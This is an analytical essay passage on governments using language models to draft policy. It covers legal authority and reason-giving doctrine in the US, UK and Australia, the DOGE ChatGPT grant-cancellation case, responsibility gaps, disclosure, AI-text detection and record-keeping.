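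Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues found much the same in three studies in Britain (*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, 2024). People wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, experts or citizens, and they preferred it to advise rather than decide.

The participants in both experiments judged descriptions of systems rather than speed limits on their own street. Whether people come to accept a model's decision might depend on whether it helps their child cross the road safely or gets them a speeding fine. Most people had also used AI much less in 2020 than they have now.

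Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment testing the principal–agent view of AI in government suggests that gaining acceptance isn't the only difficulty. They described uses of AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. When the descriptions stressed efficiency, people trusted the institution more but felt they had less control. When the descriptions also brought out the risks, such as decisions that people couldn't understand or challenge and a dependence that would be hard to reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. A minister who advertises only the lives and money saved by her automatic speed limits may therefore win support that she would lose if she also explained the risks.

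## Who has legal authority, and who answers for the result

A language model can't hold public office. The power to make a rule belongs to whichever minister, agency or council a statute names, and using software doesn't transfer it. But if a model drafts a rule setting the speed limit near schools and an official signs it without considering it, it is less clear that she has used the power herself. Courts developed most of the relevant law in cases about clerks, advisers and other agencies, and have only begun to apply it to language models.

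### Who may make an American rule

Suppose the pedestrian project were American, and Congress had given the Secretary of Transportation the power to set speed limits near schools. (In reality, states and local governments set them.) She could leave much of the work to her staff, because courts presume that Congress lets agency heads do so.

US courts presume that an agency can't pass its decisions to an outside body, public or private, unless Congress has authorised it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took this position in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), after the Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide which parts of their networks established phone companies must lease to rivals. The court's main concern was accountability, because it is harder to tell who is responsible for a decision when an outside body makes it than when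 the agency's own staff do. An agency may still take facts and advice from outsiders, as long as it doesn't rubber-stamp their decisions and call them advice.

A model fits neither category well. The Secretary can't discipline it as she could an employee, but if her staff instruct and check it, it looks more like a spreadsheet than an outside body. The company that supplies the model is clearly an outsider. If her rule set each limit at whatever the company's model published that month, a challenger could make a strong case under *U.S. Telecom*, especially if the company could change the model. A draft that she signs unread is harder to classify. The ban on rubber-stamping seems to cover it, but no known ruling applies *U.S. Telecom* to a language model.

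### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires American courts to set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on what this means is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had withdrawn a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that carmakers would mostly fit belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court rejected the withdrawal, partly because the agency hadn't considered simply requiring airbags. Under the ruling, an agency has to examine the relevant data, deal with the important aspects of the problem and connect the evidence to its choice.

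A model can easily write a preamble that appears to do all this. But the agency in *State Farm* lost because of an omission, and omissions are the errors that reviewers of a model's draft are most likely to miss. If bus companies comment that the limits will wreck their timetables and the preamble ignores that objection, the rule is vulnerable in court whether a person or a model wrote the preamble.

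The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the reason a model gives for its answer may not be the actual reason, which makes it hard for a judge to assess how the agency reached its decision. This objection is weaker if an official has considered the model's reasons and adopted them, because courts review the reasons an agency gives, even though junior lawyers who never met the agency's head may have written them. The objection is much stronger if nobody in the agency had a reason. In 2019, the Supreme Court refused to accept the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived.

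Lawyers disagree about how much human thought the Act requires. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that an agency can't outsource all of it. When an agency bases a rule on a mathematical model, courts already expect it to explain and defend the model's assumptions. They think an agency that uses a language model should likewise explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the results. They also cite a D.C. Circuit warning that officials who depend on "severely skewed" staff summaries may fail their duty to consider public comments. DOGE's plan for mass deregulation allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and a hundredth of a second per comment, which would be difficult to defend as considering the comments.

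Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, reply that nothing in the Act forbids agencies from using a model, even to recommend a policy. Agencies already hire contractors to read comments. They think a court is unlikely to ask how an agency used AI if the final rule is well supported and answers the significant objections, unless the court has another reason for suspicion. But they think an agency is safer if the model sets out three possible standards, with their advantages and drawbacks, and officials choose one, than if the model proposes a single standard and the agency simply adopts it.

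Both sides agree that a badly reasoned rule should fail, but they disagree about a well-reasoned rule that nobody in the agency thought about. One contributor to Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* argues that Congress designed the comment procedure with human intelligence in mind, so relying too heavily on AI defeats its purpose. This is a persuasive account of what Congress expected in 1946, but a judge can't use it to decide how many hours an official has to spend on a draft. Ascher himself calls the legal case against rubber-stamping reasonable but untested.

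### What the person who signs must have considered

In the 1930s, the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum charges for firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that his order was invalid if the complaint was true. "The one who decides must hear", it said. Subordinates could collect and sift the evidence, but he had to consider it himself before deciding.

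On this principle, the Secretary of Transportation could probably read a sound summary by a model instead of one by her staff, but she couldn't sign the rule without considering anything. How far the principle applies to her is unsettled, because the livestock statute required a full hearing and ordinary rulemaking usually doesn't.

The same dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, after the firms' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. The Court said the trial judge should never have allowed this, just as lawyers may not question a judge about how he reached a decision. Since then, courts have allowed such questions mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith.

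Together, the two *Morgan* rulings require an official to think about a rule but usually prevent its opponents from asking her whether she did. If she signed 300 pages after two minutes, they may never find out. Bridget Dooling points out that they may also be unable to tell that a model drafted the rule.

Models could make this easier to prove, because using them leaves records. A timestamped prompt shows what an official asked for and when, and a judge can read it without questioning anyone about her thoughts. An agency might argue that prompts are part of its confidential deliberations. The law seems unsettled on whether they belong in the record that a court reviews when someone challenges a regulation.

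### The humanities grants case

In the closest ruling so far, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, struck down the government's cancellation of more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and institutions, worth over $100m.

In March 2025 Justin Fox, who worked for DOGE, pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked about each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no and an explanation under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a project on Chinese American veterans and no for one on veterans and other residents of West Texas. Fox copied its explanations into the lists that DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel.

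The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, didn't know ChatGPT had written them. He asked DOGE to spare some of the grants, but conceded in an email that "it's your decision", and DOGE ignored his request. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters and sent them with McDonald's signature.

McMahon found that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. She also found that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants, because Congress had given authority over them to the agency's chair. McDonald's signature didn't help the government, because the evidence showed that he hadn't made the decision.

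The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this, holding that a model's classifications become the government's own when the government adopts them in its official actions. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, concludes from the case that models are tools and agencies shouldn't treat them as decision-makers. Because DOGE had no authority to begin with, the ruling doesn't settle how carefully an official with the proper authority has to read a model's draft. It also leaves open the questions about reasons, since McMahon didn't need to decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act.

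An expert council reviews grant applications to the agency, and past chairs had accepted its recommendations more than 90% of the time. McMahon treated this as the normal process. Usually following advice therefore doesn't prove that the advisers have taken over the decision, at least when Congress chose them and they have read the applications. DOGE's review met neither condition. According to *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the case, there was no example of anyone reviewing ChatGPT's explanation, disagreeing with it and acting differently.

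The plaintiffs could prove all this because McMahon made the government hand over far more than the 23 agency documents it had first produced. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that she also overruled the government's objections to questioning the officials under oath. She already had evidence that outsiders had shaped the decision, and people challenging an ordinary regulation may not have such evidence.

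The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August. No court appears to have struck down a regulation because a model drafted it, though former federal officials warn of that risk in a Bloomberg report excerpted by SEJ.

### British ministers and their officials

British law lets officials make many decisions in a minister's name. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the requisition of its food factory because an official had ordered it and the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal held that ministers have too many functions to perform personally, so in law the official's decision was the minister's. The safeguard was that the minister had to answer to Parliament for the decision, and for the choice of official if he had given important work to somebody too junior.

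A minister who wanted a model to set speed limits would be unwise to rely on *Carltona* alone. The court in that case had in mind experienced officials who exercise judgement under the minister's control. Parliament has also dealt with computers separately. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation, and that clause would have been unnecessary if *Carltona* already covered computers. This isn't conclusive, because Parliament sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. Someone could also argue that *Carltona* covers software because a minister can't personally set the limit on every residential street, and she could answer to Parliament for choosing a bad model as she would for choosing a bad official.

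Even human deputies cannot always exercise a minister's power. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to personally consider each use of a power to detain people without trial in Northern Ireland. A junior minister had signed Adams's detention order, so it was invalid.

When a model only drafts a regulation, the minister still makes it herself by signing it, so *Carltona* matters less than what she knew at the time. In a 2005 case brought by the National Association of Health Stores over a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a minister who decides personally is deemed to know everything her officials know. The court upheld the ban because the law hadn't required the minister to consider the information that officials left out. If a minister isn't automatically deemed to know what her officials know, it is hard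 to see why she should be deemed to know the contents of 5,000 letters because a model has processed them.

English courts also expect a department to consider consultation replies conscientiously. A summary that omits the bus companies' warning could put the regulation at risk if a judge thought the warning important enough.

### A letter that wasn't a decision

Australia's best-known case on the subject began in 2014, when a tax official entered some details into a system that produced a letter from a template. The letter told a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his tax debt, apparently including interest. He paid it, but the tax office then said it had never agreed to cancel the rest of the interest.

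In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The official hadn't reached a conclusion about the interest, so the letter expressed no decision. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, objected that this definition was out of date. Departments increasingly act through automated systems, and he thought it unfair to let them disown the messages those systems send people.

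The majority's reasoning protected the government in this case. It could do so again if a model set the speed limits by itself, because a resident who tried to challenge the limit on her street might be told that there was no decision to review. The reasoning would give little help to someone challenging the school regulation, because a minister who signs a draft has normally concluded that it should become law, even if she has not read all of it.

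Parliaments can prevent this problem by legislating. Australia's Migration Act, for example, treats certain decisions by computer programs as the minister's own. This gives people a decision they can challenge, but it doesn't require anyone to consider the case first.

### Where the rules on AI stop

Governments have also written rules specifically for automated systems, but most of them concern the treatment of particular people.

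| Rule | What it covers | Does it cover drafting the school speed limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The EU AI Act's high-risk list | Listed uses, including assessing people for public benefits, policing, and safety components in managing road traffic | No. Drafting policy isn't on the list |
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Solely automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects | No. The limit is a general rule for all drivers |
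| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Systems that make or support administrative decisions about a client of the government | No. The rule isn't a decision about a client |
| Memo M-25-21 from the US budget office (2025) | AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or significant effects on rights or safety | Arguably, but its examples don't include rulemaking |

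The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that help judges interpret and apply the law, but not those that help officials write it. Software that controls traffic signals may also be on the list, as a safety component. The Act also requires labels on some machine-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

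The American memo has the broadest wording. A speed limit is binding and affects safety, so a model that effectively chose it could fall within the general definition. The agency would then have to test the model beforehand, assess its impact and arrange human oversight. But agencies apply the definition themselves, and one that called the model a drafting aid could easily conclude that the memo didn't apply.

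If a model helps to refuse one woman's disability benefit, some or all of these rules may give her protections such as an impact assessment or a review by a person. If a model helps to write the regulation that takes the same benefit away from 100,000 people, the first three rules don't protect them, and the fourth does only if the agency accepts that it applies. Administrative law still covers the regulation, and privacy law still covers any personal data in the consultation replies. But agencies have no clear duty to test a model before using it to draft policy, or to show that somebody with enough time reviewed the result.

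The difference is defensible because a person refused a benefit may have nobody else to support her, whereas a general rule goes through public consultation and often through parliament. Consultation offers less protection if a model also reads the replies.

For decisions about individuals, European law has started to consider how much a person was actually involved, not just who signed. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 Britain amended its version of Article 22 of the GDPR so that the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Neither test applies to the minister's regulation.

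### Courts, parliaments and employers

Suppose a driver kills a child outside a nursery, and the model's draft of the regulation had left nurseries out. A court can quash the regulation if the department broke the law in making it, for instance by ignoring a nursery's reply to the consultation. But a bad regulation can be lawful, and courts rarely award damages for bad policy. In the humanities case, the officials were sued only in their official capacity, so the order to restore the grants applied to the government, and the officials paid nothing themselves.

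Ministers are politically accountable even when nobody has broken the law. Parliament can ask the minister why the rule leaves out nurseries, and she may have to change it or resign. This works best for failures that are easy to explain, like the invented references that made South Africa's minister withdraw his draft AI policy. A flawed definition of "school" is harder to explain, so few members of parliament will ask about it until somebody has died.

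Officials answer professionally to their employer, and lawyers usually also answer to a court or professional body. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT, while Peter LoDuca had only signed the document, without checking any of the cases. A legislative lawyer who approves a clause without reading it may not face a fine, but her employer could reasonably hold her to the same standard.

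These forms of accountability can fail separately. The department may discipline the lawyer while the minister blames "the system", or the minister may resign without anyone finding out how the nurseries disappeared.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. On the usual view, people are responsible for what they could foresee and control. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can foresee everything a learning machine will do, so it would be unfair to blame them for what they couldn't foresee, and there is no point in blaming the machine.

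Officials usually reply that whoever signs a document always answers for it, and for policy drafting this is a good reply. A draft regulation has no effect until an official approves it, so she can stop it without predicting what the model will write. She can read it, ask a colleague or refuse to sign. An official who signs without reading has chosen that risk. Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, couldn't escape responsibility by saying he hadn't known what was in it.

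The reply is weaker for the reviewer who must sign 260 drafts a year. But that is a reason to also hold responsible whoever set her workload, since they could have acted differently.

However, a model can't give a reliable account of why it left out nurseries, so the signatory can explain why she approved the draft, but perhaps not why it said what it did. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats this loss of public explanation as a separate gap from the lack of anyone to blame, and for policy drafting it seems the more serious of the two. A department that can't find out why the draft left out nurseries will struggle to prevent the same omission in its next rule.

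When a model sets the limit for each street without anyone's approval, the case is closer to the one Matthias had in mind. The minister who introduced the system still answers for choosing it, for testing it and for how quickly she corrected its mistakes. But if she did all three well, it would be odd to blame her personally for one wrong limit among thousands.

### What the supplier owes

The contract sets most of the obligations of the model's supplier. Standard terms generally leave customers to check the output. A large department can negotiate better terms, such as a fixed version of the model, notice of any change, and test results for the kind of work it plans to do. It can also insist on keeping the records it would need to explain a decision in court.

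Governments can also make demands about a model's politics. A July 2025 order by President Trump requires new federal contracts for language models to include terms requiring truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A supplier that breaks these terms and loses the contract has to pay the cost of taking its model out of service. This makes the supplier answerable for slant, but only to the government, which has the most to gain from deciding what counts as neutral.

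The people a policy affects have much less power over the supplier. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover injuries and damage to property. The dead child's parents would still have to show that a defect in the model caused the death, even though the minister chose to sign the draft and the driver chose how fast to go. A draft policy may also count as advice rather than a product. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

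A supplier can reasonably be held responsible for what only it can know or control, such as an undisclosed update or a fault it had found and kept quiet. It shouldn't have to answer for the choice of 300 metres, which the minister was free to change. A contract that made the supplier answer for that choice would also let a government pay someone else to take the blame for its decision.

### Authority and answerability in each role

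The table below assumes a British-style department. In the United States, the head of the agency that Congress names takes the minister's place.

| Role of the model | Formal authority | Who tends to have effective authority | Who answers | What that person must be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data for a priority already chosen | The minister, for the target and how to pursue it | Whoever writes the specification, or the model if nobody does | The chief analyst to the department, and the minister to parliament | Why the department counted and compared deaths as it did, with code that others can rerun |
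| Reading evidence and public comments | The minister, who must consider the replies | Whoever sets the criteria for merging themes, or the model if nobody does | The senior policy official, and the department in court | That the minister learned of every significant argument, and how officials checked for omissions |
| Proposing options | The minister | Whoever cuts the long list to a short one | The official who signs the submission | Which options officials rejected, and why |
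| Ranking options and recommending one | The minister | Whoever sets the weights | The official for the recommendation, and the minister for the choice | Who chose the weights, and whether other reasonable weights change the order |
| Writing the text | The minister for a regulation, and parliament for a bill | Whoever settles the definitions and exceptions, often the model if reviewers are short of time | The minister to parliament, and the legislative lawyer for the drafting | Which policy decision lies behind each important phrase, and that the reviewer had time to check it |
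| Making the decision | The person or body that a statute names, unless the law allows automation | The model, and the people who can change it or its instructions | The minister who introduced it, and the official in charge of running it | The legal power to automate, the test results, and a working way to overrule the model |

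## Disclosure and records of a model's part in policy

Suppose a parliamentary committee asks the minister why the school speed limit leaves out nurseries, and she replies that the drafting team made a mistake. If the committee doesn't know that a model wrote the draft, it may recommend better training for the lawyers, and the same model may then leave nurseries out of a rule about parking near schools. A committee that knew about the model could ask what officials had told it to write, whether they had tested it for omissions, and which other rules it had drafted.

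Outsiders mostly learn about a model's part in policy by luck. ProPublica's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026) relied on a single employee for its claim about the machine-drafted aviation rule. Dunn's *The silent coup* (2026) says that text written by a language model has already entered a British act of parliament, and that the officials who knew decided not to announce it. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) describes how newspaper photographs revealed that ChatGPT had been used on a prime minister's speech. The government said it hadn't used the suggestions, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the drafts.

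Governments often don't know how much their officials use AI either. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of the government's answers to written questions officials had researched or drafted with AI. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House, replied in February that the government doesn't collect that data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026).

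### Why a challenger can't get started

In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), administrative law professor Bridget Dooling explains that this secrecy makes it hard to challenge an American agency's misuse of AI in court. To argue that an agency misused AI in writing a rule, a challenger has to know that the agency used AI on that rule. Agencies don't disclose this for specific rules, and machine-written text can pass unnoticed. Under the presumption of regularity, courts also assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence that they didn't. The challenger therefore can't make the agency open its files without evidence that is itself in those files.

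The public has never known which staff members wrote a rule, or whether an industry lobbyist supplied the wording. Dooling thinks this may have been acceptable as long as people could reasonably assume that the agency controlled the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI undermines it completely.

"Completely" is a slight overstatement, because an agency whose officials settled the policy before anyone opened Gemini is still in control. But outsiders can't distinguish that agency from one where nobody settled anything, which is enough for her argument. Secrecy matters less when a rule is visibly bad. If the preamble ignores the bus companies' objection, they can sue the agency for breaching its duty to give reasons, without knowing who or what wrote the preamble. Secrecy best protects rules that nobody in the agency thought about but that have a convincing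 preamble.

### What a detector can show

Journalists have tried to fill the gap with software that detects machine-written text. In December 2026 The Telegraph reported that it had run 260 policy documents, published by British government departments over four months, through Pangram, a commercial detector. Infox.ru's *Telegraph* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of the article, says the detector classed 7% of them as wholly or partly machine-written. The highest score was 85%, for a Ministry of Defence document that AiF, a Russian newspaper, dates to 30 October. Some documents from the foreign and environment ministries scored above 70%.

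Neither Russian account includes a response from the government, but the Ministry of Defence had answered a freedom-of-information request on the subject a few weeks earlier. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify model output. The ministry may therefore have had no quick way to find out how its own document was written.

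Seven per cent of 260 is about 18 documents. How many of them a model really helped to write depends on the detector's false positive rate $f$, the share of human-written documents that it wrongly flags. If it catches a share $s$ of the machine-written ones, the true share of machine-written documents is

$$p = \frac{0.07 - f}{s - f}$$

If the detector catches every machine-written document ($s = 1$) and has a false positive rate of 1%, $p$ is about 6% and two of the 18 flags are wrong. With a rate of 5%, $p$ falls to about 2% and 13 flags are wrong. A small rate has such a large effect because it applies to the 240 or more documents that people wrote, which far outnumber the machine-written ones. Missed documents have the opposite effect. If the detector had hardly any false positives but caught only half of the machine-written documents, the true share would be 14%.

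Pangram claims a much lower false-positive rate than either of these. *Is AI writing taking over Westminster?*, an Economist article reprinted in Mint, gives the company's figure as 0.01%. At that rate, even one false flag among 260 documents would be surprising. Some independent evidence supports a low rate. For The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*, journalists ran the detector on parliamentary speeches, and it flagged very few from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran it on 3,068 American and Chinese government documents, and those from 2021 scored close to zero.

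A rate of 5% therefore looks too pessimistic, and the Telegraph's 7% is probably not just noise. But Pangram partly funded Atkinson and O'Bryan's study. Old documents also can't show whether people who read chatbot prose all day have begun to write like it. One MP told The Economist that he and his assistant joke about how often his own writing resembles AI's.

Detectors are also riskier to use on one document than on hundreds. Pangram divides a document into passages, classifies each one and reports the share it flags. A score of 85% means that it flagged 85% of the text, not that the document is 85% likely to be machine-written. It could wrongly flag page after page by an official with an unusually formulaic style. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend reporting overall trends and looking for corroboration before accusing anyone over a particular document.

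Even a perfect AI detector would only find machine-written wording. The detector Pangram flagged a policy paper by the MP Louise Haigh as mostly written by AI, and she said AI had been used for "version control". The group behind another flagged paper said one of its authors had used Claude to make two people's sections sound alike. If so, the ideas in both papers may have been entirely human. It is worse for accountability when a model shapes the policy but a person writes the text. If an official lets a model cut sixty options to three and then writes up the three herself, a detector will find no machine-written text in her paper.

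This makes it hard to interpret Atkinson and O'Bryan's finding of no sign of AI in their sample from the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules. The American sources with the highest scores were an army journal and news releases from a defence research agency, neither closely involved in policymaking. China's internet regulator, by contrast, writes many of the country's AI rules and had one of the highest scores, with an average of 13% of each document flagged. The American result is some evidence that agencies weren't pasting in much machine-written text. But the sample ended in April 2026 and contained only documents that mentioned AI, and it can't show whether models helped decide what the rules said.

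### The tariff formula

Guessing a policy's origin from its content is harder still. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners. For countries with which the United States had a large deficit in goods, the rate was roughly

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{imports} - \text{exports}}{\text{imports}}$$

If the United States bought $100bn of goods from a country and sold it $40bn, the tariff was 30%. Commentators soon asked several chatbots for an easy way to set tariffs that would balance trade, and got much the same formula. Many people concluded that the government had taken its formula from a chatbot.

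A chatbot may have suggested the tariff formula, but the match between the formula and chatbots' answers is weak evidence that one did. Anyone who wants a tariff that rises with the trade deficit, and has one evening to calculate it for a hundred countries, might well divide the deficit by imports. The commentators also knew the formula before they wrote their prompts. Suppose a chatbot would suggest this formula 80% of the time, and officials working without one would choose it 40% of the time. The match then doubles the odds that a chatbot was involved, so someone who had thought this 20% likely should raise their estimate to 33%.

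Critics could judge the formula without knowing where it came from, because the government published its method. Economists could object, for example, that a trade deficit doesn't measure how unfairly a country treats American goods. The formula's origin would matter to someone asking whether any official had considered that objection, and nothing the government published shows whether one had.

### What a useful record contains

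A good record lets someone who wasn't there work out which choices the model made and which ones people made. The record for the school speed limit would need six things.

| What to keep | Example | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its version and its settings | The supplier's exact version number and the date | Whether a newer version would write a different clause |
| Every prompt, including those whose answers nobody used | "Make the case for lower speed limits" | Whether someone asked for only one side, or ran the question until they liked the answer |
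| The sources supplied | The collision records and the consultation replies | Whether the model ever received the bus companies' letters |
| The options discarded | "500 metres: covers most of the town" | What the minister could have chosen |
| The changes made by hand | A lawyer replaced "must" with "may" | Which important words a person chose |
| The reviewer's reasons | Half a page in her own words | Whether anyone thought about nurseries |

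A written protocol like Turobov and Coyle's would cover much of this for the consultation replies. Software can save the first three items automatically. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, describe a system that logs the version of the rules it applied, the evidence it retrieved and the time, and sends doubtful cases to a person. They tested it with a small model on 600 questions about organisations' policies, such as whether a plan complied with a policy. By their own measure its records were complete every time, but only 54% of its answers were right, so a department could have complete records of a bad draft.

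A record is still useful when the model's explanations are unreliable, because somebody can run the same prompt again. If 18 of 20 new drafts leave out nurseries, the prompt or the model is the cause, and other rules may have the same gap. If only one does, the original omission was bad luck, and the department's reviewers should have caught it. This test works only while the supplier keeps the old version of the model available, which the department could require in the contract.

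### Getting the records under freedom-of-information law

In March 2025 New Scientist used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. His department refused a request for his full history because it mixed personal and official use, but released the official part.

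The prompts were fairly harmless and don't show what Kyle did with the answers, but they do show that a minister's prompts can be official records. The regulator, the ICO, has since said in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the Act covers both the text that public authorities' staff generate with AI for work and the prompts they used. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority has to search it when someone requests information, and can't withhold a model's answer just because it contains an error.

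The Act covers only information that an authority holds, so a tool that deletes each conversation leaves nothing to request. The ICO tells authorities to move official material from AI tools into their records systems, but an official in a hurry may not do so.

Exemptions can also block a request. In 2024 a team reviewing British defence policy used AI to help analyse over 8,000 consultation answers. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* (2024) reports that the team refused to name the program, its owner or the value of the contract, citing exemptions for defence, commercial interests and information due for later publication. A transport department would be unlikely to be able to use the defence exemption. It could use the one for policy still under development, but would have to weigh this against the public interest.

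Freedom of information requests can also be too slow to help with a legal challenge. An English authority normally has 20 working days to reply, and appeals can take many months, but a challenge to a regulation generally has to reach court within three months. Requests do little about the first step in Dooling's argument either, since people are unlikely to ask for the prompts behind a rule if they don't know that a model drafted it.

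### Rules that don't wait for a request

Fourie and colleagues propose disclosing the use of a model in every case. Their CRAFT principles, published in July 2026, are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. They argue that people need to understand how a policy was drafted before they can accept it as legitimate, so disclosure should become more detailed as the model's role moves from improving the language to contributing to the substance. Correcting a comma might need only a line of disclosure, while ranking options would need a full account. They don't consider undisclosed use plagiarism, because a model isn't an author whose work somebody has taken.

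This seems the right principle, but the boundary is hard to find in legal text. An official could ask a model only to tidy a clause, and the model could change "must" to "may" to make it read better, which would change the policy. It would be safer to decide how much to disclose by comparing the text before and after the model's edits.

Fourie and colleagues disclose at the end of the document that they used a model to help collect and synthesise sources, to criticise parts of the draft, to write the first version of a table and to help with the final edit. The note is short and clear about the tasks. They don't name the model or say which of its output they rejected, which hardly matters for a short set of principles but would matter for a regulation.

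British civil service guidance relies more on the individual official. In September 2026 the government advised staff to use AI only when necessary and to keep prompts short, partly to save energy. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had the page rewritten within days because it didn't reflect the government's ambitions for AI. The new version tells officials that they are responsible for anything they produce with AI and must check it for errors and bias (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*). It doesn't give a committee a record to review afterwards.

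American agencies must publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) examines the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory. The inventory has 82 numbered items, some of which aren't public, and many current uses are routine, such as scheduling and comparing documents. An inventory can show that an agency has a drafting tool without showing which rules the tool drafted. Atkinson and O'Bryan note that defence and intelligence agencies are exempt, and government auditors have found other agencies' lists incomplete or inaccurate.

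Some bodies volunteer more information about their use of AI. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which checks British departments' assessments of what new regulations will cost, published an account of its own use. It says its system can check whether an assessment followed the Treasury's method, but can't judge whether the assumptions are defensible. It was also considering using its past opinions to improve AI drafting, but admitted that this might only teach the system to imitate the committee's house style. The account reveals a good deal about the committee's methods, but nothing about any particular opinion.

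### What disclosure costs

Officials may become less frank if they expect their prompts to appear in a newspaper. They may not ask a model for the strongest objections to their minister's plan, although this is one of its best uses. They might also ask on their own phones, which would leave the department with no record. The department can reduce this risk by keeping all records but publishing little until the decision is final. In the meantime, a court or an audit office could see the full record in confidence. In Bovens's account of accountability, the body that judges officials doesn't have to be the general public.

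Keeping records also takes time. If the reviewer with 260 drafts a year spends half an hour writing her reasons for each, that is 130 hours, or about 8% of her working year. The department can hardly expect her to fit this into the six hours she has for each draft. Having a model write her reasons would save the half hour, but the record would lose most of its value. The department could instead require the full record only when a model has affected the substance of a policy, and let software save the prompts in other cases.

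Disclosing AI use can also count against the person who does it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. This gives officials a reason not to disclose, and politicians seem reluctant too. When The Economist asked the British MPs whose speeches the AI detector Pangram flagged most often, they usually responded with surprise and denial. A compulsory disclosure rule would at least apply to everybody, rather than penalising only those who choose to disclose.

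If every document carries the sentence "AI may have assisted in preparing this publication", readers will soon stop noticing it, and it won't help those who still read it. A label for the school regulation could read: "A model drafted clauses 1 to 6 from the minister's decision. Officials chose the distance and added nurseries." This is only one sentence longer, and a bus company could use it to decide which parts to question first.
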